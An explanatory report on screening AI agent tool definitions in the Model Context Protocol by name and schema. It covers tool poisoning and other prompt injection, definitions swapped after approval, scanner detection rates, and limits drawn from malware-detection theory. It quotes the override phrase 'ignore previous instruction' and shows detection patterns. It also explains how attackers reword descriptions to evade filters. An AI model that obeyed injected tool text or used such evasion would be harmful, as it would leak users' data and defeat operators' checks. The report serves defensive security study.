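# Can name-based screening of agent tool definitions stop capability misuse?

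## What a tool definition tells a screener, and who writes it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model can act as well as write text. To make this possible, developers connect the model to tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database or send an email when the model requests it. The model receives a *tool definition* for each tool, a short text containing its name, a description and a list of parameters. Name-based screening means accepting or rejecting a tool based on the words and patterns in its definition. A model provider, a tool directory or a company's security team may screen tools in the hope of preventing agents from causing certain effects, such as the theft of private files.

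In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how a model without tools suggests steps, and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. An agent does these things itself. It can act on a bad suggestion without a person carrying it out, so it matters which tools the agent gets.

Most research on tool definitions concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. As Beretta, Carlock and Pease point out in *MCP Tools*, tool use is older than MCP, and many of the same weaknesses exist without it. But the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) already treats MCP as the de facto standard, and the release notes for the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) report close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main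 software kits. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools. The application in front of the user, the *host*, runs one *client* for each server to exchange messages with it. A server may run on the user's own machine or on a stranger's.

### One tool call from start to finish

Take an office assistant with five ordinary tools:

| Name | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Return the text of a file | `path` |
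| `write_file` | Save text to a file | `path`, `text` |
| `run_command` | Run a command in the terminal | `command` |
| `fetch_url` | Download the content of a web address | `url` |
| `send_message` | Send a message to a contact | `recipient`, `text` |

Tools like these are common. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on GitHub for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Of these tools, 14.8% accessed the web, 6.1% accessed files and 5.0% ran terminal commands.

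The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the five definitions. The user then asks the assistant to summarise the notes in a file and send the summary to a colleague. The client passes this request to the model together with the definitions. The model picks `read_file` and fills in the file's path as an argument. So far the model has produced only text, in the form of a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each parameter.

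Depending on the client's design, the user may have to approve the call. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to refuse, though Beretta and colleagues observe that people who run agents now tend to accept calls wholesale. The client forwards the request to the server as a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the tool's *implementation*, the code that opens the file and returns its text. The client adds that text to the model's context (all the input available to the model), and the model then calls `send_message`.

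Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP agents, write down exactly what the model has to go on at turn t:

cₜ = (h, p, Sₜ, R≤ₜ)

Here h is the system instruction from whoever set up the agent, p is the user's task, Sₜ is the set of tool definitions available at that turn, and R≤ₜ is everything that tools have returned so far. The model M samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends only on this context, aₜ ~ M(· | cₜ). The formula does not include the tools' implementation. A screener who works from definitions reads only Sₜ and so has less information than the model.

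### The parts of a definition

In MCP's format, a full definition of the file-reading tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "title": "Read a file",
  "description": "Return the text of a file in the project folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Where the file is, relative to the project folder"
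      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier the model uses to call the tool. The specification recommends that it have at most 128 characters, contain no spaces, and be unique within its server, though tools on different servers may share a name. The `title` is for display to people. The `description` is free text that the model reads to learn what the tool is for and when to use it. The `inputSchema` is the machine-readable list of parameters, which in this example is a single required string called `path`. Parameters can also have free-text descriptions. The schema fixes the form of an argument but, in this example, hardly restricts its content, since any path is a string. An optional `outputSchema` describes the form of the results in the same way.

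Programmers often let software generate the tool definition from their code. In FastMCP, a popular kit for building servers, the developer marks an ordinary function as a tool. The kit then uses the function's name as the tool's name, the explanatory note beneath it as the description, and its parameters as the schema. Beretta and colleagues show this with a function that adds two numbers. All 1,856 tools in the collection by Shi, Fu and colleagues had a name, a description and an input schema, but 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, in about fifteen tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, so a word filter usually has at most a line of text to work with. Only 7% of the descriptions mentioned any security restriction.

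The `annotations` look most useful to a screener. They are optional, and MCP has four that concern behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing in its environment, `destructiveHint` marks one whose changes may destroy something, `idempotentHint` marks one that a client can safely call again with the same arguments, and `openWorldHint` marks one that interacts with the world outside a closed domain. If a tool's author omits them, a client should assume that the tool can modify things, perhaps destructively, that repeating a call is not safe, and that the tool interacts with the outside world. Most tools have no annotations; Shi, Fu and colleagues found them on 325 of their tools, about one in six.

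The specification, however, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. According to the post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, objected during the review that it was hard to see what a client should do with a flag it could not trust. As a compromise, the protocol calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. The documentation for the C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter. It says clients should never base a decision about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server, including the title.

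The same distrust should apply to the name and the description, because the same person writes them and MCP has no mechanism for comparing any of it with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool as a pair, its definition and its code, and describes a "visibility gap" in which the model can observe the definition but has to infer the code. A definition screener has the same gap, so a screener who rejects a tool for its name is relying on what the tool's author says about it. The researchers checked 19,200 pairs and found that the definition and the code did not match in 9.93% of them.

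### Who writes the definition

*Capability misuse* is using an agent's tools to cause an effect that the screener is meant to prevent. For the office assistant, that effect might be a private file leaving the company. How much the tool definitions can reveal about attempted misuse depends on who wrote them and what that person wanted.

Researchers have mostly studied outside authors who deceive the user. Such an author publishes a server with a useful tool, and the user installs the server alongside others without realizing that the tool's description contains instructions to the model. This attack, called tool poisoning, is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a model processes so that the model acts against the wishes of the people entitled to direct it. Microsoft (2026) warns that changing a tool's metadata can redirect an agent as effectively as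 changing its system prompt. A poisoned tool can affect the agent without running. In one example from Beretta and colleagues, the description of a tool for inspirational quotes alters what the model does with a payment tool.

The security company Invariant Labs publicly disclosed tool poisoning in April 2025, and OWASP, a software security foundation, now ranks it third on its list of MCP risks. The most thorough measurement is in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), which tested 45 attack scenarios, 26 of them through the description field, against 18 models in 12 frameworks (the software kits developers use to assemble agents). The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. In about an eighth of the successes, secret data verifiably reached the attacker's address; in nearly two thirds, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call.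 Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, but differed little between frameworks, with nine of the main ones falling between 23% and 26%. An audit of the code of all twelve frameworks found no deliberate defence against poisoned definitions, so nobody screens definitions in those frameworks unless the developer adds a check.

A check at installation may also miss later changes. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change, and the NSA notes that such a change can often take effect without fresh approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server, connected alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp, got the client to expose the user's messages. The malicious server presented a harmless tool definition at installation and replaced it after the second use.

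A screener has something to find in a poisoned tool definition because the attack has to be in text that the model will read, and the user would want it found. When an outside author puts the harm only in the code, the screener has nothing to find in the definition. Of the 82 malicious server variants in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), 52 behaved differently from the original but had byte-identical definitions.

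The situation is different when the definition's author is the operator, meaning whoever sets up and runs the agent. For example, a company might buy access to a model and write its own tools, one of which does something the model's provider forbids. The provider is the screener, while the operator wants the capability and knows what the tool does. Because the operator writes the function, it also writes the definition, and it has every reason to choose words that the model will understand and the provider will overlook.

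The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rule about trusted servers doesn't help the provider here, because it depends on whether the client trusts the server, and an operator trusts its own. The MCP maintainers suggest that a company can base policy on annotations from its internal servers, which is sensible as long as the company and the screener want the same thing.

The success rates for tool poisoning also don't apply to misuse by an operator. The attacker in Shaikh and Montaruli's study cannot change the system prompt, the user's messages or the framework's code, and the attacker in Birhan and colleagues' study cannot change the system instruction. An operator controls all of these, so the definition is only one of several texts from which the model can learn what a tool is for. The model may still refuse a task that it recognises as harmful, but that refusal comes from its training rather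 than the screening.

In the remaining case, the definitions of all five tools are honest, but a user, or text that someone has planted in a web page or an email, leads the agent to misuse them. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these two routes. In direct prompt injection, a user with a valid login asks for something that the agent ought to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in content whose author had no authority to give them. For example, a page that the office assistant downloads with `fetch_url` might contain an instruction to send a file to a stranger, which would leave the definitions of `read_file` and `send_message` unchanged.

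The MCP server Markdownify has a tool described as "Convert a webpage to markdown". The description was reasonable, but the code accepted almost any address. Shi, Fu and colleagues explain how an attacker could get the model to request pages from inside the server's own network. A filter that rejected this definition would also have to reject most tools that open web pages.

Siu and colleagues argue that even the action itself does not establish whether it is misuse. One of them went through all 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and constructed a plausible legitimate reason for every one. For instance, moving $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 could be a house buyer's down payment under a daily transfer limit. One researcher invented these scenarios, so they don't show how often such requests are innocent, and a bank might reasonably ask for confirmation anyway.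 But they show that whether an action is misuse can depend on who asked for it and why, and a tool definition contains neither.

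## How name and schema filters work, and what they catch

The simplest name filter rejects any tool whose definition contains a word from a forbidden list. Working filters add several steps, partly so that one rule covers many spellings and partly so that a single word doesn't get a harmless tool rejected. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a fairly typical filter, mcp-sec-audit, which searches a server's Python code and tool definitions for keywords and patterns from a rulebook.

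Some rules in the rulebook detect signs of what a tool can do, such as writing files, and others detect phrases meant to manipulate the model, as in a poisoned description. Many innocent tools write files, so matching a capability word only determines which policy the screener applies. A manipulative phrase, however, is a reason to suspect the tool's author.

### The five tools, step by step

The office assistant's five tools can go through a small filter of the same general design, with made-up rules and weights.

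The filter first normalises the text by replacing unusual characters with standard ones, splitting names at underscores, hyphens and capital letters, and converting everything to lower case, so `read_file`, `readFile` and `Read-File` all become "read file".

It then looks for keywords and regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a whole set of strings, for example:

`\b(run|execute)\b.*\b(command|shell|terminal)\b`

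This pattern matches any text in which "run" or "execute" comes somewhere before "command", "shell" or "terminal". The `\b` marks the edge of a word, so "prune" doesn't count as "run". Most software treats an underscore as part of a word, so without the normalising step the pattern would miss the name `run_command`. The first stage of *MCP-Guard* (2025), a layered defence, works this way. Its patterns include sensitive file paths, such as `.ssh/` and `/etc/passwd`, and an `<IMPORTANT>` tag that can carry hidden instructions in a description.

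The filter also looks for patterns in the input schema. A schema can restrict a string to a list of permitted values, but the schema of `run_command` doesn't restrict `command`. The filter looks for unrestricted string parameters whose names suggest a risky capability (`command`, `code`, `path`, `url`). If the schema allowed only the values `status` and `version`, the pattern would not match, which is the right result provided that the code enforces the schema. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) uses a similar pattern to look for tools that return files they shouldn't. Its system combines a schema search for path-like parameters with code analysis to choose which tools to test.

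The filter then assigns the hits to capability classes. Huang and colleagues use labels such as `file_read`, `file_write`, `command_exec` and `network_outbound`. A company can write a policy about these classes more easily than about words, because it cares whether an agent can run commands, whatever the tool is called.

Finally, the filter computes a score. Each class c has a weight w for how serious it is, and each finding has a confidence q between 0 and 1:

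score = Σ w(c) · q(c)

In this example, the confidence is 0.6 if only the words match and 0.9 if a schema pattern also matches. The weights are 50 for running commands, 30 for writing files, 25 for outbound network traffic and 20 for reading files.

| Tool | Matching words | Matching parameter | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | read, file | `path` | `file_read` | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
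| `write_file` | write, file | `path` | `file_write` | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| `run_command` | run, command | `command` | `command_exec` | 0.9 × 50 = 45 |
| `fetch_url` | fetch, url | `url` | `network_outbound` | 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 |
| `send_message` | send, message | none | `network_outbound` | 0.6 × 25 = 15 |

With a threshold of 40, the filter rejects only `run_command`. With a threshold of 20, it also rejects `write_file` and `fetch_url`. An agent can still use the remaining two tools, `read_file` and `send_message`, to send a private file to a stranger. A threshold low enough to catch both would reject all five of the office assistant's tools.

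The filter has made no mistake here. It put every tool in the right class, because the definitions are honest and plainly worded.

### When a name is only a label

Companies also control tools with allow lists, which admit only the listed tools, and deny lists, which admit all tools except those listed. Both also rely on names, but an allow list can be very reliable where a word filter is not, because a different party connects the name to the code.

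Suppose the company's own software has a table that maps `read_file` to a function its engineers wrote and reviewed. When the model calls `read_file`, the software runs that function, and it rejects calls to any tool missing from the table. The name only identifies which function to run, so the engineers could change it to `tool_17` without weakening the control. But if a stranger's server offers a tool called `read_file`, a screener who accepts it because of its name is treating the name as evidence of what the code does, even though the stranger chose the name.

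An allow list of references is ordinary access control, and it works as long as each name keeps pointing to the code that someone approved. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found that this condition failed when they connected the code editor Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. Cursor gave the model the name of each tool's server, but it always ran the tool that came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other one. When they reported this, the vendor classified it as a functional issue.

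A server's address can also pass to a new owner. Li and Gao found 304 listed servers whose owners had renamed their GitHub accounts, leaving the old names free for anyone to register, and another 212 whose owners had deleted their accounts. An allow list that identified these servers by address would admit whatever the next owner of the account name put there.

One remedy is pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of what it approved and refuses anything that no longer matches. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, includes a scanner that enforces pins and checks allow lists. Pinning the definition alone would miss the malicious servers, described earlier, that changed only their code. A client can pin code only for programs on its own machine, because it can't see a remote server's code.

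An organisation can also keep the list in one place. *MCPGuard* (2025), a separate project from MCP-Guard, describes a registry in which only trusted administrators can add servers, and in which policies specify which agents may use each server.

Deny lists are weaker, because they stop only what somebody has already identified. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend that hosts keep both kinds of list, but their experiment shows that a deny list could quickly fall behind. Their generator assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts, and they calculate that ten tools and ten resources (data that a server offers) are enough for more than a million different servers.

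None of this helps a model provider much when it screens an operator's tools, because the operator's software maps names to functions and the operator can change that mapping. The provider can rely on a name to identify a function only for tools it runs itself, and has to treat any other name as evidence of what the tool does.

### What the filters caught

Huang and colleagues ran mcp-sec-audit on 491 samples from *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of tool poisoning. In each test, the agent gets the tools of a real server, one poisoned tool and an ordinary user request. The filter flagged 367 of the 491 samples, or 74.7%.

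The paper also reports a 100% detection rate for samples in which "capability indicators are present". This is true by construction, because an indicator is whatever the rulebook is written to detect. The rate excludes the other 124 samples, which had no explicit indicators for a keyword search to find. The 74.7% rate includes them, so it is the figure to use.

Even that result may overstate how well the filter works. Of its 663 findings in the flagged samples, 380 were ordinary capabilities, most often writing files. A harmless tool that writes files would produce the same finding. Only the other 283 had labels that describe an attack, such as `prompt_injection` or `tool_sequence_hijack`. The scores were also low, averaging about 10 out of 100. Huang and colleagues suggest that a development team could automatically block any server that the toolkit rates as a critical risk. The toolkit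 rated none of the MCPTox samples above medium, so that rule would have blocked none of them.

MCPTox contains only attacks. Li and Gao used their own tool, MCPInspect, to look for poisoned descriptions in public directories. They took the phrase "ignore previous instruction", listed synonyms for each of its three words, and searched for every combination, such as "ignore earlier command". They also searched for labels that attract a model's attention, such as `<important>`.

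Li and Gao had collected 67,057 servers, but MCPInspect could extract tools from only about 31,000. It found suspicious descriptions in 18. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. In five others, the author had apparently meant no harm but had told the model to call another tool. For example, the description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to call a second tool that removes them from the inbox. Li and Gao checked only the descriptions that MCPInspect flagged, so nobody knows how many attacks it missed. The low count could mean that poisoned descriptions are rare in public directories or that their authors use wording MCPInspect doesn't detect.

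Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, so they knew in advance that every server was malicious. They tested the servers with mcp-scan, a popular scanner that combines pattern matching with an analysis of how data could flow between tools, and it caught four of the 120.

mcp-scan mainly reads tool descriptions, but most of the twelve attack categories in the test targeted other parts of a server, such as its start-up code or the results its tools return. Only one category consisted of attacks on tool definitions, and all four servers that mcp-scan caught had poisoned tool descriptions. Its result on the attacks it was designed for was therefore closer to four in ten than to four in 120. The lower figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to install a server, though, because an attacker can choose any of the twelve categories.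 mcp-scan also has to start the server to read its definitions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished.

Cisco publishes a scanner with ten sets of rules in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tested those rules on recorded agent sessions, some of which had tampered servers. The rules flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 others, so sessions with a successful attack were no more likely to raise an alarm. Some of the others also had a tampered server whose attack had not taken effect, so not all of those alarms were false. Many of the attacks left the tool definitions unchanged, and others expressed the usual manipulative instructions in words that weren't in the rules.

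### Why most alarms are false

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scanner reliability so far. The researchers collected 64,611 different servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and got more than 37,288 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but they often disagreed with one another, and fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. Some of these scanners also use language models, so the figures don't measure word filters alone.

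In a much smaller test, reported in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt ran pattern matching over 433 tools and got 27 alerts, of which 6 were real concerns. Eight alerts were for prompt injection, all triggered by ordinary instructions such as "You MUST call this function first". Another nine flagged one browser-control server for taking screenshots and running scripts, which it was designed to do.

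Even a fairly accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms if harmful tools are rare. Suppose a hypothetical directory has 10,000 tools, 50 of them harmful. The filter catches 75% of the harmful ones, about the rate mcp-sec-audit achieved on MCPTox, and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The 10% is an assumption, because Huang and colleagues tested only malicious or deliberately vulnerable examples.

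- True alarms: 0.75 × 50 = 37.5
- False alarms: 0.10 × 9,950 = 995
- Share of alarms that are true: 37.5 / 1,032.5 = 3.6%

A reviewer would find about one harmful tool in every 28 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, the review would take 86 hours and leave 12 or 13 harmful tools in the directory.

In general, if π is the share of tools that are harmful, r the share of harmful tools that the filter catches, and f its false positive rate, then:

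share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so f must be πr / (1 − π), which is 0.38% in this example. Catching more harmful tools helps much less than lowering f. If a filter caught all 50 harmful tools but still flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only 4.8% of its alarms would be true.

The assumed 10% is within the range that researchers have measured. Cankurt's 21 mistaken alerts on 433 tools make a false positive rate of at most 5%. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) found higher rates for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It ran two scanners on 60 pairs of skills. Without their language-model stage, Cisco's scanner missed 66.7% of the harmful skills and withheld 18.3% of the harmless ones, and a scanner called SkillSpector missed 46.7% and withheld 45.0%. Applied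 to the same imaginary directory, the measured rates give these results:

| Rates from | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 75% | 10% | 37 | 995 | 3.6% |
| Cisco's scanner on skills | 33.3% | 18.3% | 17 | 1,821 | 0.9% |
| SkillSpector on skills | 53.3% | 45.0% | 27 | 4,478 | 0.6% |
| Cisco's YARA rules on sessions | 15.9% | 16.3% | 8 | 1,622 | 0.5% |

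A reviewer who picked tools at random would be right 0.5% of the time. The measured rates come from skills and sessions, not from a real directory of tools, and a harmless skill that closely resembles a harmful one is more likely than an average tool to raise a false alarm. The rates in a real directory may therefore be better, but they would have to be at least ten times better before a directory could reject tools based on the filter alone.

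### What the filters are good for

Filters are much better at taking inventory. Most tool developers have no reason to hide what their tools do, and a company that has connected dozens of servers may not know which of them can run commands. A `tools/list` request to each server is enough to find out. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and counted 687 tools on them that could run terminal commands without any access control. Padilla points out that an attacker can take the same inventory. mcp-sec-audit also suggests precautions for each capability it finds, such as giving a file-handling tool access only to the folders it needs. If the filter flags a tool wrongly, the company has taken an unnecessary precaution but can still use the tool.

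An inventory can miss a lot, however. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports results from Schipper's public index of MCP servers, which uses a keyword detector for permissions. The detector found nothing on 27,352 of the 33,222 servers whose tools the index had captured. Schipper warns that this does not mean 82% of servers are safe, only that their definitions contained none of the keywords. Many dashboards also give the same green mark to servers that a scanner has examined and servers it has never examined. Schipper's index labels a server "insufficient evidence" if it would have received a good grade without anyone having read its code. It gave 1,944 servers this label.

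Filters also catch attackers who copy published examples of tool poisoning, because the Cisco rules contain phrases from them. A careless attacker would start from material like the demonstrations that MCPInspect found. Somebody has to keep the phrases up to date, though. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, tested Cisco's rules unmodified to show how much depends on this maintenance, and the rules did worse than classifiers trained on examples. New rules can at least be deployed quickly, and MCP-Guard can load them without stopping.

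The other advantage is that these filters are fast and cheap to run. The servers in Schipper's index published an average of 3,657 releases a day in the month to early September 2026. Zhao and colleagues also tested a scanner that has a language model read the code, and each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. At that rate, checking every release would cost around $1,800 a day and keep 25 scanners running around the clock. A large company could pay for that, but a volunteer directory probably couldn't. The keyword check in mcp-sec-audit took less than two seconds on a test tool, so one machine could check a day's releases in about two hours.

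This makes a filter attractive as the first of several checks, but its place in the sequence determines which of its mistakes a later check can correct. In the full version of the scanners that *RuntimeTickets* tested, the language model checks only the skills that the pattern stage admitted, so it can catch a harmful skill that the patterns missed but can't restore a harmless one that they blocked. The system in *My Credentials, Please* does the opposite. It tests only the tools that its filters flag, so it can clear a harmless tool but can't catch a harmful one that the filters missed. In the directory of 10,000 tools, blocking every flagged tool would remove 995 harmless ones, while testing only the flagged tools would leave 12 or 13 harmful ones untested.

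## How far the comparison with malware signatures holds

Filters for tool definitions borrow much of their method from antivirus software, which has searched files for known patterns for almost forty years. That experience is a good guide to what a tool screener can expect with poisoned descriptions. The comparison is misleading for most other kinds of capability misuse, because a tool's name is tied much less closely to its code than a malware signature is to the malware's code.

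### From file hashes to emulation

A *signature* is a fixed pattern that analysts take from known malware and search for in new files. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. A file whose hash is on a list of known malware is almost certainly a copy of that malware, but changing a single byte changes its hash. According to an older manual for ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, hashes are the easiest signatures to create but work only against "static malware", which stays the same from copy to copy.

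A pattern of bytes can cover many variants. In the format described in ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format*, an analyst writes out a fragment of the malware in hexadecimal, two characters to a byte, and puts wildcards where the copies differ. Two question marks match any one byte, and an asterisk matches any number of bytes. Real signatures mostly describe machine code, but ordinary words show the principle. The bytes for "send" are 73 65 6e 64 and those for "file" are 66 69 6c 65, so:

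- `73656e64??66696c65` matches "send file", "send_file" and "send-file"
- `73656e64*66696c65` also matches "send me the file"

Each wildcard catches more variants, but it also makes a match with a harmless file more likely.

Virus authors responded by making the copies differ more. An encrypted virus stores most of its code in scrambled form, with a new key for each copy. Only the short routine that unscrambles it stays the same, so analysts took their signatures from that routine. A polymorphic virus varies the routine too. A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code, so two copies do the same thing with different instructions. The testing institute AV-TEST had 28,613 different malware files in its database in 1994 and counted almost 5.5 million new ones in 2007. It distinguished files by hash, so every variant of a virus added to the count.

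Antivirus companies then added heuristic analysis, which looks for features that are common in malware and rare elsewhere. Many early viruses attached themselves to the end of a program and changed its beginning so that it jumped straight there. Legitimate programs didn't do this, so a scanner could flag the jump without knowing the virus. Companies also added emulation, in which the scanner runs a file briefly in a simulated computer. An encrypted virus has to unscramble itself before it can do anything, and the scanner can then search the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. (Some malware recognises the simulation and behaves well until it is over.)

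Researchers also tried to match what code does instead of how it is written. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) tested one such detector, which examined programs without running them. It looked for programs that locate their own file and then copy it elsewhere, as a worm does when it spreads. Inserting extra instructions doesn't fool this kind of detector.

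Moser and colleagues started with three worms that this detector and four commercial scanners all detected. They automatically rewrote the worms so that values such as memory addresses were very hard to work out without running the program. The worms still worked, but the detector and the scanners from Kaspersky and Ikarus now missed all three. The scanners from McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. McAfee's scanner had detected the other two by some bytes of stored data that the rewriting hadn't changed. When the researchers overwrote those bytes, it no longer detected even the original worms.

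Moser and colleagues expected the same rewriting to defeat a semantics-aware detector that Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues published in 2005, but they inferred this from the detector's design and did not run it. They concluded that scanners also need to observe programs as they run, because most disguises of this kind stop working then.

### What Cohen proved

No improvement to these methods could have produced a perfect scanner. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that changes other programs so that they contain a copy of it, possibly a modified one. Cohen then showed that no program can recognise every virus:

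1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes, and it outputs "virus" if the program can infect others and "clean" if it can't.
2. Someone else can then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code.
3. C infects other programs if D outputs "clean" and does nothing if D outputs "virus".
4. If D outputs "virus", C infects nothing, so C is not a virus and D is wrong.
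5. If D outputs "clean", C infects other programs, so C is a virus and D is wrong again.

The detector D is wrong about C in both cases, so it isn't perfect. The argument assumes nothing about how D works, so it applies to every possible detector.

C is a contrived program, and a real scanner could reject anything that contains a copy of the scanner. Perfect detection would still be impossible, as Evans shows with a different proof in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files so that P cannot infect anything, and then adds a real infection as a final step. The combined program infects other files if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector could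 therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. P can be any program and need not contain the detector.

The limit on detecting viruses is one case of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It says that no program can correctly answer a question about what programs do for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Whether a tool ever sends a private file to a stranger is such a question. The theorem doesn't limit name filters, which can always determine correctly whether a tool's name contains the word *shell* because they only have to check text. But the person screening tools wants to know how they behave, and a name filter doesn't check that.

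These results show that every detector must be wrong about some programs, but as Evans points out, a detector could still be right about nearly all of them. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle a detector could check every state the computer can be in. This is impractical, because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states.

A screener can also choose how to balance false alarms against missed threats. Antivirus companies accept some of both. A cautious tool directory could reject any tool unless its code is simple enough for a reviewer to confirm that it never uses the network. The directory would exclude many harmless tools, but it wouldn't have to solve an undecidable problem.

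Cohen also expected people to accept both kinds of error, but warned that if a system restricts information sharing whenever it might be dangerous, its users can share less and less and may end up isolated from one another.

Cohen also concluded that any particular virus can be detected, but that some virus can evade any given detector. An earlier text, Cohen (1984), compares this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* to the cowboy saying "ain't a horse that can't be rode". Cohen's sample virus put the number 1234567 at the start of each file it infected. A scanner could look for that number until someone released a version with 123456.

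Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about whether observing behaviour could do better because they have different tasks in mind. Cohen argued that it can't be perfect either. Cohen's detector has to determine whether a use is legitimate, and a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) may legitimately be used to compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that interrupts malicious behaviour could not be perfect, but this monitor only has to stop an action that somebody has already defined as forbidden. Evans agrees that the hard part is writing this definition without also forbidding useful behaviour.

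### A name is not a piece of the code

A filter that reads only tool definitions faces a simpler limit than Cohen's, one that can be shown without a self-referring program. Suppose two tools have the same definition, but one has harmless code and the other has harmful code. The filter must give both the same result, so it is wrong about one of them. A faster computer or a better model wouldn't help, because the definition doesn't contain the information needed to tell the tools apart. Every definition filter faces this problem with the 52 malicious server variants mentioned earlier, which have byte-identical definitions.

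A malware signature is harder to evade than a name filter, because analysts take it from the malware itself, usually from the code that runs. To remove the pattern, the malware's author has to change a working program without breaking it. The code behind a tool called `read_file` would run just as well if the tool were called `tool_17`. Screening tools by name is therefore closer to a mail filter that rejects attachments called `virus.exe`. This comparison slightly understates the value of name filters, since a model uses a tool's name to decide when to call it, and an evasive name may make the tool harder for the model to use.

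Malware signatures are also more specific than the words in a name filter. Analysts choose a signature because, as far as they know, it occurs only in malware. Mistakes are rare enough to make the news, as in 2010, when a McAfee product misidentified a normal part of Windows XP as a virus and left computers restarting repeatedly. The capability words in a name filter are more like heuristics, but a heuristic is useful only if the feature it detects is rare in harmless programs, and harmless tools routinely match these words.

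An antivirus scanner can also usually read the whole file, but a screener cannot read the code of a remote tool.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tool code, adds that traditional malware often exploits a system flaw or relies on a user to start it, whereas a malicious tool runs because an agent chose it for a task. The tool can then use any files and passwords the agent can reach. This involves no flaw, so there is no exploit for a scanner to recognise. When an agent misuses legitimate tools, such as the office assistant's `read_file` and `send_message`, there is also no malicious code from which an analyst could take a signature.

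### When the description is the payload

The comparison with malware signatures holds well for tool poisoning, because the text of a poisoned description is itself the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm. Cohen observed in 1987 that data and programs are not fundamentally different, since an interpreter can run typed text as a program. A language model is a much less predictable interpreter, but it does act on the text it is given.

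A filter that searches descriptions for "ignore previous instruction" therefore examines what causes the harm, as a virus scanner does. The attacker can't simply delete the phrase and must find another that still works on the model. Li and Gao's search for every combination of synonyms, described earlier, used the same idea as ClamAV's wildcards.

Name-based screening also shares the weaknesses of malware signatures. A new wording gets past the filter just as a rewritten virus gets past an old signature, and Hu and colleagues note that attackers can often craft descriptions to evade text-based detectors. Antivirus analysts can rely on a processor to carry out the same instruction the same way every time, but a model may ignore a poisoned description, as happened in most of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. A matching phrase is therefore evidence of an attempt, but little indication of whether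 the attempt would succeed.

The likenesses and differences are easiest to compare side by side:

| | Malware signature | Capability words in a definition | Attack phrases in a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check reads | The malware itself | The author's account of the code | Instructions that the model will read |
| Source of the patterns | Known malware | Names of risky functions | Known attacks |
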